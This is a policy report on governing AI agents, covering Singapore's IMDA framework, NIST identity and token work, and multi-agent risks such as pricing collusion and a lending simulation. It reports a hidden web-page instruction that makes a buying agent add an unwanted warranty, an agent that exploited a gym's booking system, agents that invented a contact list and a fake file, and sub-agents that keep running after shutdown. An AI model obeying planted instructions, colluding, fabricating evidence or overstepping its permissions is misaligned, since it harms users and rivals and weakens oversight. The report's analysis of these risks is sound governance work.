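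CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes a command to back up a database and explains that it will compress the copy, save it in a particular folder and leave the original unchanged. The explanation is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the copy is unencrypted, so anyone who can open the file can read the whole database. An engineer who relies on the explanation could approve the backup without considering who has access to that folder. Tencent gives no figures on how often its engineers catch a harmful command, and in Anthropic's test of a similar product, most people missed the harmful command.

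### Is the human a reliable backstop?

Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, argues that nearly every framework treats AI agents as the main source of risk and assumes that the people supervising them will keep the system safe. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, gives the example of call centres, which demand full transcripts and kill switches for AI voice agents but judge the human staff who handle the same calls mostly from periodic samples. Hardoon would judge people and AI by the same measures, including real-time monitoring of staff for fatigue.

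The article appeared on 8 April, before the revision, and does not name Singapore's framework. The digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), had already recognised part of the problem, warning that people tend to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. In May, IMDA added suggestions for measuring the supervisors, by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, and by looking for people whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Hardoon's criticism therefore applies only partly to the revised framework.

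The new measures are weak evidence of attention. As with a bank's payment reviewers, a low override rate may only mean the agent is usually right. Response times can identify a reviewer who clicks within a second, but not one who reads her email for 20 seconds first. IMDA sets no threshold for either measure. Planted errors would again be a more direct test, and IMDA already recommends something similar for technical controls. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, it advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work.

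Hardoon would also apply these measures to established human work, which IMDA's framework does not cover. This could make comparisons fairer. Suppose an agent misclassifies 2% of insurance claims and experienced staff misclassify 4%. Strict controls on the agent alone might push the work back to staff, who make more errors. The agent may still need closer monitoring, because it can repeat one mistake across every similar claim within minutes. Hardoon expects many employees to resist closer monitoring of staff and acknowledges that some would find it dehumanising.

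### Testing and gradual release

The PDPC's 2020 advice on testing mostly covers the model, including whether it gives consistent results and copes with faulty input. In the third part of the new framework, IMDA recommends also testing how an agent reached its result. It says testers should check whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, with the right inputs, and whether it asked for approval when it should have. They should also repeat the tests, because an agent may respond differently to the same request, and test agents both separately and together.

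Google and three Singapore agencies found a problem of this kind when they tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. The agent included personal details that the application didn't need in a significant number of cases. Someone who checked only whether the form was complete could have missed this. The agent's recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew about the applicant. IMDA warns elsewhere that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions, so the record suggests a cause but does not prove it.

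IMDA also recommends releasing agents gradually, and its case study is GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services. GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third, Claude Code, in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use them, and only on less critical systems. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, drew up a list of approved connections and tested its safeguards against simulated attacks.

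IMDA published the revision as the second phase was beginning. That phase extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to contractors. GovTech's own developers get the approved connections first, starting with the design tool Figma. GovTech also lets users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where some commands need no approval, because constant approval requests were tiring the people who had to answer them.

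The restrictions in the first phase limited both the possible damage and what GovTech could learn. A trial of an agent that has no outside tools can't reveal how it would misuse them, so each new connection needs its own trial. GovTech's gradual approach allows for these trials, but the case study includes no error rates and no condition for moving to the next phase. Another organisation would have to set its own condition, such as a maximum number of unauthorised actions per thousand tasks.

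After release, IMDA advises organisations to monitor agents, pause them after serious alerts and review any significant change. It suggests a full review for a new model but a lighter one for minor changes such as refined instructions. The lighter review could be risky because some models in the purchasing experiment described earlier broke a legal rule more often after a change to their instructions. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after every change to the instructions would be safer and need not take long.

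IMDA has since turned its testing advice into a starter kit. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), the kit was released on 14 October and covers the tools an agent used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made and whether it kept to its permissions. IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others, which may help businesses that lack the expertise to test their own.

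### What users need to know

The 2020 framework encourages organisations to tell customers when they use AI and to offer a way to challenge important decisions. The fourth part of the new framework extends this disclosure to what an agent may do, which data it can access and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The software company Workday, for example, gives users of its recruitment agents a factsheet that also lists what the agents cannot do, such as make hiring decisions.

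Employees who work with agents should also learn how agents commonly fail and keep enough skill to do essential tasks without them. IMDA warns that agents may take over the entry-level work through which new staff learn. An organisation could then lack people who can recognise an agent's mistakes or carry on the work when it breaks down.

IMDA's advice is less convincing where it suggests asking users to double-check all the information an agent provides. An employee may have the records to do this, but if a refund agent wrongly tells a shopper that she has no right to her money, she would have to research consumer law to find the mistake. The retailer is much better placed to check, and a notice asking customers to verify everything should not replace the retailer's own tests.

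### Is the framework having an effect?

The case studies show that some organisations use these practices, but they are weak evidence that the framework caused those organisations to adopt them. GovTech began its rollout three months before the framework existed. Organisations submit case studies about their own work, and some, including Dayos, sell the technology they describe.

Surveys don't settle the question either. Mitchell (2026), in *Singapore agentic AI adoption rises to 51% in 2026*, reports that the share of Singapore enterprises using agents rose from 22% to 51% in a year, based on a survey of 200 senior leaders by the software company ServiceNow. HCAMag's *Agentic AI adoption in Singapore more than doubles in 2026* reports from the same research that more companies also have formal processes for testing and auditing AI. They may have introduced these processes because of the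 framework, or because they now use more AI. An official survey of 2,560 private-sector establishments in early 2026, reported by TechNode Global, found that most had not adopted AI.

A clear advantage of voluntary guidance is that IMDA could revise it in under four months, but the government may not rely on it alone. In October, the digital ministry maintained that existing guidelines apply to the risks of agents but said it was reviewing safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the ministry is considering stricter measures for high-risk uses of AI.

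Public bodies elsewhere have also published guidance on agents, often within one area of law. Guidance from Britain's CMA covers consumer law, and a note from France's CNIL covers data protection, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Both authorities can penalise businesses that break the underlying law. IMDA's framework covers more subjects, from permissions to staff skills, but a business faces no penalty merely for ignoring its advice.

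### Errors that spread and agents run by others

The May revision added a discussion of how agents affect one another. A mistake can grow as later steps build on it, and IMDA gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that leads to ordering too much or too little. Suppose a retailer wants to hold 500 kettles and has 400, but its inventory agent reports 40. The purchasing agent then orders 460 instead of 100, even though it did its own job correctly.

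IMDA recommends that agents exchange data in a fixed format instead of free text, and share only limited memory. A fixed format makes it less likely that unintended instructions pass from one agent to another, but it would not catch this error, because 40 is a valid number. The retailer would need to compare the figure with a recent stock count or cap order sizes.

Agents with different goals can also conflict. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. A retailer that runs both can find the conflict in testing and decide which agent should prevail. IMDA shares the CMA's concern that competitors' pricing agents could settle on higher prices. But its controls for interacting agents depend on an organisation's ability to configure or test those agents, and a retailer can't do either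 with a competitor's agent.

The framework offers more help with agents from a supplier. IMDA advises organisations to settle responsibilities by contract and to ask the supplier for a separate identity for each agent, logs of its actions, and information about its capabilities. If the supplier can't provide enough, the organisation should restrict what the agent does or find an alternative. As a simpler precaution, the drug company MSD by default confines agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's platform, so they can't act freely across MSD's other systems. This works even if MSD knows little about how an agent makes decisions, though it rules out some useful automation.

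A business has fewer options when dealing with someone else's agent. Chee describes a case in Australia in which an agent meant to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. IMDA's advice on selecting, limiting and testing agents would not have helped the gym, because the gym had not deployed the agent. The gym could fix the weakness, but it could treat agents differently from human customers only if it could recognise them.

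IMDA wants agents to have identities that they can prove cryptographically. This will probably take shared standards, because one organisation can't make everyone else's agents carry such identities. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 4 November that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents. She was responding to a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure.

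## US standards work: identifying agents and tracing their authority

Agents can prove who they are to businesses around the world only if those businesses accept the same kinds of proof. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance, is doing much of the work on shared methods. NIST published its general framework for AI risk in 2023, before agents were common, and began most of its work on agents in 2026.

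### Does the 2023 framework assume a slow, single system?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides AI risk management into four functions. A retailer with a refund agent would first set policies and decide who is responsible for the agent (govern). It would work out what the agent is for, whom it could harm and which parts come from suppliers (map). It would test the agent before launch and regularly afterwards (measure), then decide which risks to tackle first and prepare for failures (manage). Each function consists of outcomes, and the retailer chooses how to achieve them.

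The framework calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, but it doesn't require a person to approve anything. An appendix describes arrangements that range "from fully autonomous to fully manual" and gives video compression as an example of a use that may need no oversight.

The provision on stopping a system is equally unspecific. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says an organisation should have mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. It also calls for safety metrics that reflect real-time monitoring and response times, but sets no response time. A retailer could satisfy these provisions with an automatic halt within a second, or with a manager who switches the agent off after reading a weekly report. The framework lacks the detail that a fast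 agent needs, although it doesn't make the human-pace assumption.

It comes closer to the single-system assumption, since nearly every outcome concerns "the AI system". However, the introduction recognises that a system's interactions with other AI systems can create risk, and several outcomes cover suppliers' components. NIST also says that systems may deserve lower priority at first if they interact only with other computer systems and were trained on non-sensitive data. This suggestion is now outdated, because a company could misread it as a reason to worry less about an agent that deals only with other agents, even though NIST adds that such systems can still affect people indirectly.

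A notice above the online version says that NIST is revising the framework.

### Berkeley's version for agents

In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile that adapts the NIST framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the profile's six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Under the profile, agents at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to their role.

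The profile provides much of the missing detail on how to stop an agent. Monitoring software should shut an agent down automatically if it tries to access data outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort. A shutdown can be partial; for example, a retailer could block an agent from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions. The organisation should investigate the cause before restarting the agent. The profile also recommends testing agents together.

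Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the profile still treats agents as if they worked in separate, reviewable steps. Some of its checkpoints depend on how long an agent has run unsupervised or how many requests it has sent to other software, and the agent may already have made the decisions that matter before it reaches them. This is a fair criticism of those checkpoints, but PPC Land reports that the profile also calls for checks on an agent's plan before it acts and for human approval of outside communications, so not all of its oversight comes after the fact.

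The article's objection to the shutdown advice is stronger: "Killing the parent does not recall the children." An agent may have passed tasks and access keys to other agents, which continue after it stops. The article promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, but this problem exists whichever catalogue a company uses. To stop those agents, the company has to know they exist and whose authority they are using.

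### What NIST has published and what is still a draft

NIST's work on agents began in January 2026, when its AI centre, CAISI, requested information on how to measure and improve the security of agents, with responses due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). On 17 February, CAISI launched a wider programme, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST says it is worried that people will be slow to adopt agents they can't trust or that can't work together, so the programme promotes agents as well as trying to make them safer.

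The planned security controls are the part of this work most specific to agents, and they are behind schedule. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an "overlay" is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to a particular use. One planned volume will cover single agents, such as coding assistants, and groups of agents that coordinate on a complex workflow.

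An outline from NIST (2026) puts that volume last in a series of five. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources. But the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper and the outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. (The new title follows a presidential order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence".) The outline concerns predictive AI, and one of its examples is software that screens CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. An employer could use the outline to secure the part of a recruitment agent that scores candidates, but not the part that sends emails and calls on other agents.

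Two finished documents are useful in the meantime. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting tokens, the digital passes that computer systems use. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, check and cancel tokens.

The other, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), was published jointly by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. It recommends that they restrict which networks an agent can reach, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and be able to stop agents' activity quickly. It also recommends coordinating with affected parties after an incident. Such coordination would have given Services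 Australia an earlier warning about the Medicare breach, although these practices are voluntary too.

| NIST's work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI risk management framework | Published in 2023, under revision |
| Concept paper on agent identity and authorisation | Draft from February, comments closed in April |
| Security controls for single and multiple agents | Planned as the last of five volumes |
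| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final, September |
| Practices for incidents in training and testing | Version 1.0, October |

### One purchase, three steps

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing login and permission standards to agents. The main standard is OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, confirms who has logged in. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, already relies on both.

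These standards work well when one person authorises one piece of software, but they can stop working when a purchase passes through two agents. For example, a shopper wants a washing machine for no more than $600.

First, she connects her personal agent to her account at a payment service. The service asks her to log in and approve what the agent may do, then issues an access token. The token typically identifies her account, the software that will use it, the permissions she granted and when they expire. If the agent then makes a payment, the service can record that this agent acted with her consent. The service could not distinguish the agent's payments from her own if she had given the agent her password instead.

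Next, her agent asks a buying agent run by another company to find and pay for a machine. The payment service has no record of this request. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that OAuth tokens belong to a particular service and don't cover dealings between agents. A token can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, or track one agent across several services. The shopper's instructions, including that the machine must fit a 24-inch gap, are recorded only in the two companies' logs, if they keep any.

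Finally, the buying agent finds a machine for $560 and calls the payment service. The service's record depends on what the agent presents.

| What the buying agent presents | What the payment service sees | Can it trace the payment to the shopper? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own company's access key | The buying company paid | Only if that company recorded whom it was acting for |
| The first agent's token, passed along | The shopper's own agent paid | Yes, but the buying agent is invisible |
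| A new token for this purchase | The buying agent paid on behalf of the shopper's agent, with her consent | Yes |

Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, can produce the third kind of record, but all the companies involved have to support it, and the payment service has to trust whoever issued the new token. These conditions are easier to meet inside one company than among three that have never dealt with one another. Booth and colleagues request public comment on how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's approval, but they do not answer these questions.

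### Narrow permissions that expire

A complete record of who acted does not limit what they can do. The shopper's original permission may simply allow her agent to make payments. The new token could instead allow one purchase of up to $600 within the next 30 minutes. A thief who stole it after 20 minutes would have ten minutes to spend at most $600. With a 90-day token for an account with a $5,000 limit, the thief could spend far more and would have weeks to do it.

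Expiry also partly solves the problem of agents that continue after their "parent" has stopped. If the shopper switches off her own agent, the buying agent may not be notified, but its token stops working within half an hour. That is soon enough for a single capped purchase, but an agent that sends 100 emails a minute could send another 3,000 in that time. The email service would need to check before each message that nobody had cancelled the permission. Expiry also helps little if an agent can renew its own token without anyone checking that the person still wants it to act.

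Narrow permissions are hard to set when nobody knows in advance what a task will involve. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least access it needs if its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". For example, the washing machine might need a $60 installation kit, bringing the total to $620. The agent would then have to ask the shopper again, which adds to approval fatigue, unless she had set a looser limit at the start.

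### Identifying other people's agents

Booth and colleagues plan to start with agents inside businesses and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. This is a sensible place to begin because a business controls its own agents, but shops and banks that deal with customers' agents need help with the agents this stage leaves out. NIST promises research on identity for interactions among agents in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which may eventually fill this gap.

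A year earlier, Chan and colleagues had proposed a broader approach called "agent infrastructure", which consists of shared systems outside the agents. They argue that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons. Three parts of the infrastructure concern identity. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Certification lets someone vouch for a particular property of an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can include information about its identity binding and certifications.

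Identifying each running copy is useful because thousands of people may use the same product for different purposes. If one customer's agent attacked a gym's booking system, the gym could block that agent and still accept bookings from other customers' agents. IDs could also link the buying agent to the shopper's agent, which ordinary tokens don't do. Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, which a business could close in an emergency while people kept using its website.

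It is hard to get companies to adopt agent IDs, because the first to do so gains little until other businesses recognise them. A tool for undoing an agent's mistakes, by contrast, is useful even if nobody else has one. A business that receives requests from both agents and ordinary software also can't easily refuse all requests without an ID, because ordinary software doesn't have one either.

IDs also work best on agents whose owners want to cooperate. Hugging Face's attackers used stolen credentials, and an agent that can steal a password may be able to steal an ID. Certificates can mislead too. Chan and colleagues describe a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A study found that sites with the company's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

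### Privacy, cost and bad purchases

An agent can have an ID that doesn't reveal its owner's name. Chan and colleagues compare such an ID to a car's number plate, which most people can't trace to the driver, and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's details and release them when there is a legal need. But if an agent used the same ID everywhere, a pharmacy, a lender and a recruitment site could combine their records and learn a lot about its owner. Using a different ID for each service would make this harder, but the intermediary would still know which IDs belonged together and would attract hackers. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers, so some uses of agents may be better without a link to a person.

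Logs raise a similar concern, because recording everything an agent does can amount to continuous surveillance, as the Berkeley profile acknowledges, according to PPC Land. The profile recommends that organisations log only what they need, encrypt it and set a maximum period for keeping it. That period should not be too short, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach in logs more than a month old and might have missed it if it had deleted them after 30 days.

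The profile also warns that managing the risks of agents takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI, and that competition may lead some companies to spend too little on it. A large bank has the resources to check IDs and issue tokens for single purchases. A small gym will probably have to rely on its booking platform, which could then decide whose agents to allow and might favour its own.

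Knowing an agent's identity doesn't show whether an authorised action was a good one. Suppose the seller's web page contains a hidden instruction telling visiting agents to add a $39 warranty. The buying agent obeys, and the total comes to $599. Every token is valid, the payment is within the limit, and the record leads correctly from the payment service back to the shopper, even though she never wanted a warranty. The machine might also be the wrong width, at 27 inches. The record would help her find out which companies were involved, but not which agent made the mistake or who should pay for it.

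A record of purpose would help more. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. If the shopper's agent put "washing machine, at most 24 inches wide, no extras" in a signed request, the payment service would have little way to check the machine's width, but the shopper could later show that the buying agent had ignored her instructions. If the request said only "washing machine, up to $600", even a perfect record would show that the purchase stayed within her instructions.

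## Agents from different organisations: proposals for governing their interaction

An agent can identify itself, stay within its permissions and pass every test its provider sets, but still cause harm when it interacts with other agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and warn that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation.

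### Failures that separate tests can miss

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but use methods that clash. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained one on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the extra training. Each trained model followed its own country's rules, so each would have passed a test against those rules.

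GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Businesses' agents could still miscoordinate over small differences. For example, a supplier's agent may take "delivery date" to mean the day the goods leave the warehouse, while the buyer's agent takes it to mean the day they arrive.

In this taxonomy, conflict covers any case in which agents with different goals reach a result that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. Overfishing is the classic example. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the national government, describes simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery or pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although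 a sustainable strategy was available. Testing one agent alone would have shown that it was good at catching fish, but not that a group of agents would exhaust the fishery.

Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete, as when two shops' pricing agents keep the price of a kettle high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports simulations in which two agents that gave weight to future profits settled on prices about 22% above the competitive benchmark. With three such agents the markup rose to 36%, but with four it was only 11% and with five 3%. When agents built on language models competed with agents that used an older learning method, prices stayed near the competitive level. Prices therefore depended heavily on the number and mix of competitors, an effect that no test of a single agent could measure.

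*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which small changes to the wording of agents' instructions substantially changed how far prices rose. When the researchers inserted concerns about a price war into an agent's reasoning, its prices rose significantly.

### A lender whose every check passes

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, describes the experiment closest to a regulated decision. It simulated 200 automated components that approve or refuse loans. The components all belong to one institution and are simple decision rules, not language models. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has short credit histories ("thin files"), so the components' estimates for that group are less certain.

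Each component scores an applicant by estimating their creditworthiness and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Ignoring random error, the score is *μ* − *λs*, where *μ* is the estimate, *s* is its uncertainty and *λ* is how cautious the component is. The uncertainty is 0.65 for thin-file applicants and 0.30 for the others. If *λ* is 0.3, thin-file applicants lose 0.195 and the others lose 0.09, a difference of about 0.1. If *λ* rises to 1, the difference grows to 0.35.

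The local check required a component to give the same decision to any two applicants with the same score. Every component passed every time. Meanwhile, a shared signal about losses on the whole loan portfolio made all the components more cautious. Over 400 rounds, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, averaged over 20 runs. In a second version, software monitored the overall gap and, when it passed 5 points, reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and corrected the rest. The gap stayed at 5.2 points.

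The harm didn't require 200 components, though. A single very cautious component would also refuse more thin-file applicants, and comparing its approval rates for the two groups would show this. The local check failed mainly because it compared only applicants with equal scores and ignored how the components had produced those scores.

Looking at all the components together still makes it easier to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose each component handles 20 applicants from each group a month and approves about half. A ten-point gap between the groups' approval rates at one component could easily be chance. Across 200 components, the bank has 4,000 applicants from each group, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two or three points.

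### How far the simulations carry

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state that their effect sizes will not transfer to real lending. They claim only to have shown a mechanism, which is fair, since they chose the uncertainty figures and the pressure towards caution themselves. The pricing simulations have the opposite weakness. They use real language models, but their results change so much with the wording and the number of sellers that they can't predict prices in any particular market.

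Some experiments also show less than people claim. Nugteren cites one in which two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, but in under 3% when used separately. The study was about adversaries who deliberately combine safe models, so it is good evidence that a malicious person can get around each model's safeguards, but weak evidence that ordinary agents will do this by accident.

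Some evidence comes from real settings rather than simulations. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate. Reid and colleagues also describe a mid-2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

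So the mechanisms can operate outside a simulation, but nobody knows how often they cause harm. Reid and colleagues found from talks with companies that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions in mid-2026, so researchers have little to observe. The Gradient Institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It advised companies to combine several kinds of evidence and to expose a system to real conditions in stages. This advice is sensible while nobody can say how well a simulation predicts what happens in deployment.

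### Grading controls by who shares an organisation

The Gradient Institute's 2026 framework sorts deployments by the least amount of common governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Common governance | Example | Who can act | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A retailer's stock and purchasing agents | The retailer | Fixed message formats, tests of the whole system, a shutdown that also stops sub-agents |
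| Several organisations accept shared rules | Sellers' pricing agents on an online marketplace | Each seller and the marketplace | Agreed definitions, joint tests, monitoring of all sellers, automatic pauses |
| No shared rules | A personal agent contacts a shop it has never dealt with | Each organisation for its own agent; standards bodies and governments for shared systems | Narrow permissions, treating every other agent as untrusted |

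A company would first identify its row, then choose controls based on what could go wrong. The main objection is that the company may not know which row it is in. A retailer may believe that its refund agent deals only with people, but its row changes when a shopper sends her own agent without saying so. Reid and colleagues warn about this mistake and also describe how an agent can leave a governed marketplace by following a link from another agent.

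The framework also offers the least help where companies have the least control. Without shared rules, an agent needs some way to check whom it is dealing with, but no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents yet. The report describes this as a gap that no company can close alone, but makes no policy recommendations. A company can use the framework to work out where its own controls are no longer enough, though a regulator would still need to turn the framework into duties.

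### Testing agents together

Nugteren argues that as agents increasingly work with other companies' agents, providers will find it harder to call the resulting risks unforeseeable and leave them out of the risk management that Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires. No provider can test against every possible partner, so Nugteren proposes testing types of situation, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different goals. Under this proposal, the European Commission would require these tests where contact with other companies' agents is foreseeable. Once pilots had shown what works, technical standards would add protocols for test environments shared by several providers.

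Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace operator could provide the test environment and make participation a condition of entry. A company that doesn't know its future partners can build stand-ins for their agents, including copies of its own, but these are a poor substitute. Two copies of the model trained on US driving rules, for example, would both have moved right and passed each other, so testing them together would not have revealed the problem.

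The main objection to joint testing is the number of runs it requires. Ten companies' agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Because agents can respond differently each time, an operator might test each pair and group in three situations, 20 times per situation. That would take 2,700 runs for the pairs and 7,200 more for the groups of three. Testing only the pairs would be risky, because three agents raised prices further than two in the pricing simulations. When one company updates its agent, the operator has to repeat the tests for nine pairs and 36 groups of three.

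Companies may also be reluctant to show a rival how their agent negotiates. An independent laboratory could run the agents without revealing one company's design to another. Even then, an agent that behaves well in the test may behave differently when real money is involved, so joint tests can't replace monitoring.

### Duties according to who can see what

Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each party can observe. Model developers would document how their models are known to behave around other agents, and state where they had not tested this. System providers and deployers know the actual setting, so they would be mainly responsible for testing in it. The Commission would set this out in guidance. The AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would give deployers templates for requesting identifiers, logs and safeguards before they buy an agent.

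In the earlier recruitment example, the vendor holds the records, so it would have to check whether applicants with career breaks were getting fewer interviews. The screening company would have to disclose that it had never tested its scores with the vendor's cut-off of 70.

If a company's duties depend on what it observes, it could reduce them by observing less. The vendor might delete the invitation records after a week and then claim that it couldn't have noticed a pattern. Regulators could prevent this by basing the duty on what a company could observe with reasonable effort. A harder problem is that the company best placed to notice a fault may not be able to fix it. An employer might notice that its shortlist has changed but have no access to the model that changed it, so it would need a contractual right to make the supplier investigate.

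### Pooled monitoring and incident analysis

The AI Act requires providers to analyse how their high-risk systems interact with others, but Nugteren points out that it gives them no mechanism for sharing what they find. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations in a shared environment agree to pool monitoring data and incident reports. The environment's operator would look for patterns across all the agents, such as prices that rise together, and could pause trading automatically. Each participant would also sign the records of its own agents' actions, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident across several companies. The signature would show only that the company stands by its record, which could still be false.

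Banks have already tried a version of this. In a 2025 trial by the payment-messaging network Swift, 13 banks detected fraud better by sharing patterns instead of customer data. All of them lose money to fraud, so they had a common reason to take part.

Sellers whose agents keep prices high have no such reason to pool their data, which is the strongest objection to voluntary pooling. The marketplace operator could collect the data, but if it takes a percentage of each sale, it also earns more when prices rise. A competition authority may therefore need access to the data. The operator should also avoid passing one seller's data to another, since detailed information about rivals could make coordination easier.

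Another difficulty is deciding what to monitor. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested two monitoring programs on simulated agents. One watched for a forbidden action, and the other for any change in the overall mix of actions. With false alarms held to the same limit, the second gave a median warning of 65 rounds before a violation, compared with 12 for the first. However, the researchers had designed the agents to change their harmless actions first, which favoured the second program. That program would give no early warning of a harm that appeared without such a change.

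Nugteren's proposals for joint incident investigations and incident reports from outsiders would give the AI Office a larger role. The office would also need specialists in multi-agent systems and regular contact with competition and sector regulators. By analysing incidents together, investigators can find a cause that no single company could find in its own logs, but they can start only after somebody has noticed harm.

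### High-risk because of autonomy and tools

Nugteren discusses a 2025 proposal by Yousefi and colleagues for a "Risk Jump", under which a highly autonomous system would become high-risk even if its field of use is not on the AI Act's list. Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but would not treat autonomy as a yes-or-no question. Nugteren would also base the classification on whether an agent can start work long after the original instruction, and on what its tools can reach. An agent that only queries a search engine would rank well below one that can move money or send messages in terms of risk.

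This would close part of the coverage gap for general-purpose agents, including linked agents that the Commission's draft guidelines don't cover because the agents share no high-risk purpose.

Nugteren suggests that the Commission could use its power under Article 7 to add categories to the high-risk list. That power is probably too narrow, because it only lets the Commission add uses within the eight areas already on the list, and a shopping agent falls outside all of them. A rule that applied in every field would need new legislation.

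The threshold for high-risk status would also be hard to set. One low enough to include an agent that buys household goods could impose the Act's fullest duties on thousands of fairly harmless products, while a higher one would encourage providers to design agents that stay just below it. And because high-risk status mostly gives each provider duties for its own system, it would do little about harm that arises when systems interact.

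### Applying the proposals to the lender

The lending experiment makes it possible to compare the proposals on one problem. The table assumes that a real bank ran the same components.

| Proposal | Would it have caught the gap? | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading by organisation | No, but it would show that the bank could act alone | Before launch | Little beyond staff time |
| Testing the components together | Yes, if the test included the loss signal and ran long enough | Before launch | A realistic simulation, repeated after changes |
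| Duties by visibility | No, but the bank would be responsible for looking | Before launch | Documentation and contracts |
| Monitoring all the components | Yes | Soon after the gap passed 5 points | Manual reviews, false alarms and possibly more bad loans |
| Incident analysis | Possibly | After applicants or staff noticed a pattern | An investigation, after many refusals |
| Classification by autonomy | No, because credit scoring is already high-risk | Not applicable | No added benefit |

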